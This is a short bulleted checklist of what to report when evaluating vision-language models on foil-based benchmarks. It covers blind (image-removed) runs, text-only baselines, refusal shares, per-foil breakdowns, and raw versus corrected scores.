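- the number of items, the chance level, and an uncertainty estimate that allows for items with the same image or template
- each model's score with and without the image, and how the image was removed (no image, a grey one or noise)
- the prompt for the blind run, the share of refusals, and how often the model succeeds on repeated attempts
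- the best blind score from any text-only model, including a probe trained on the test's own items
- all of these scores for each type of foil and each direction of replacement
- results on paired or edited images for which the foil is true
- the raw score next to any corrected one, with the value of α and the data used to choose it
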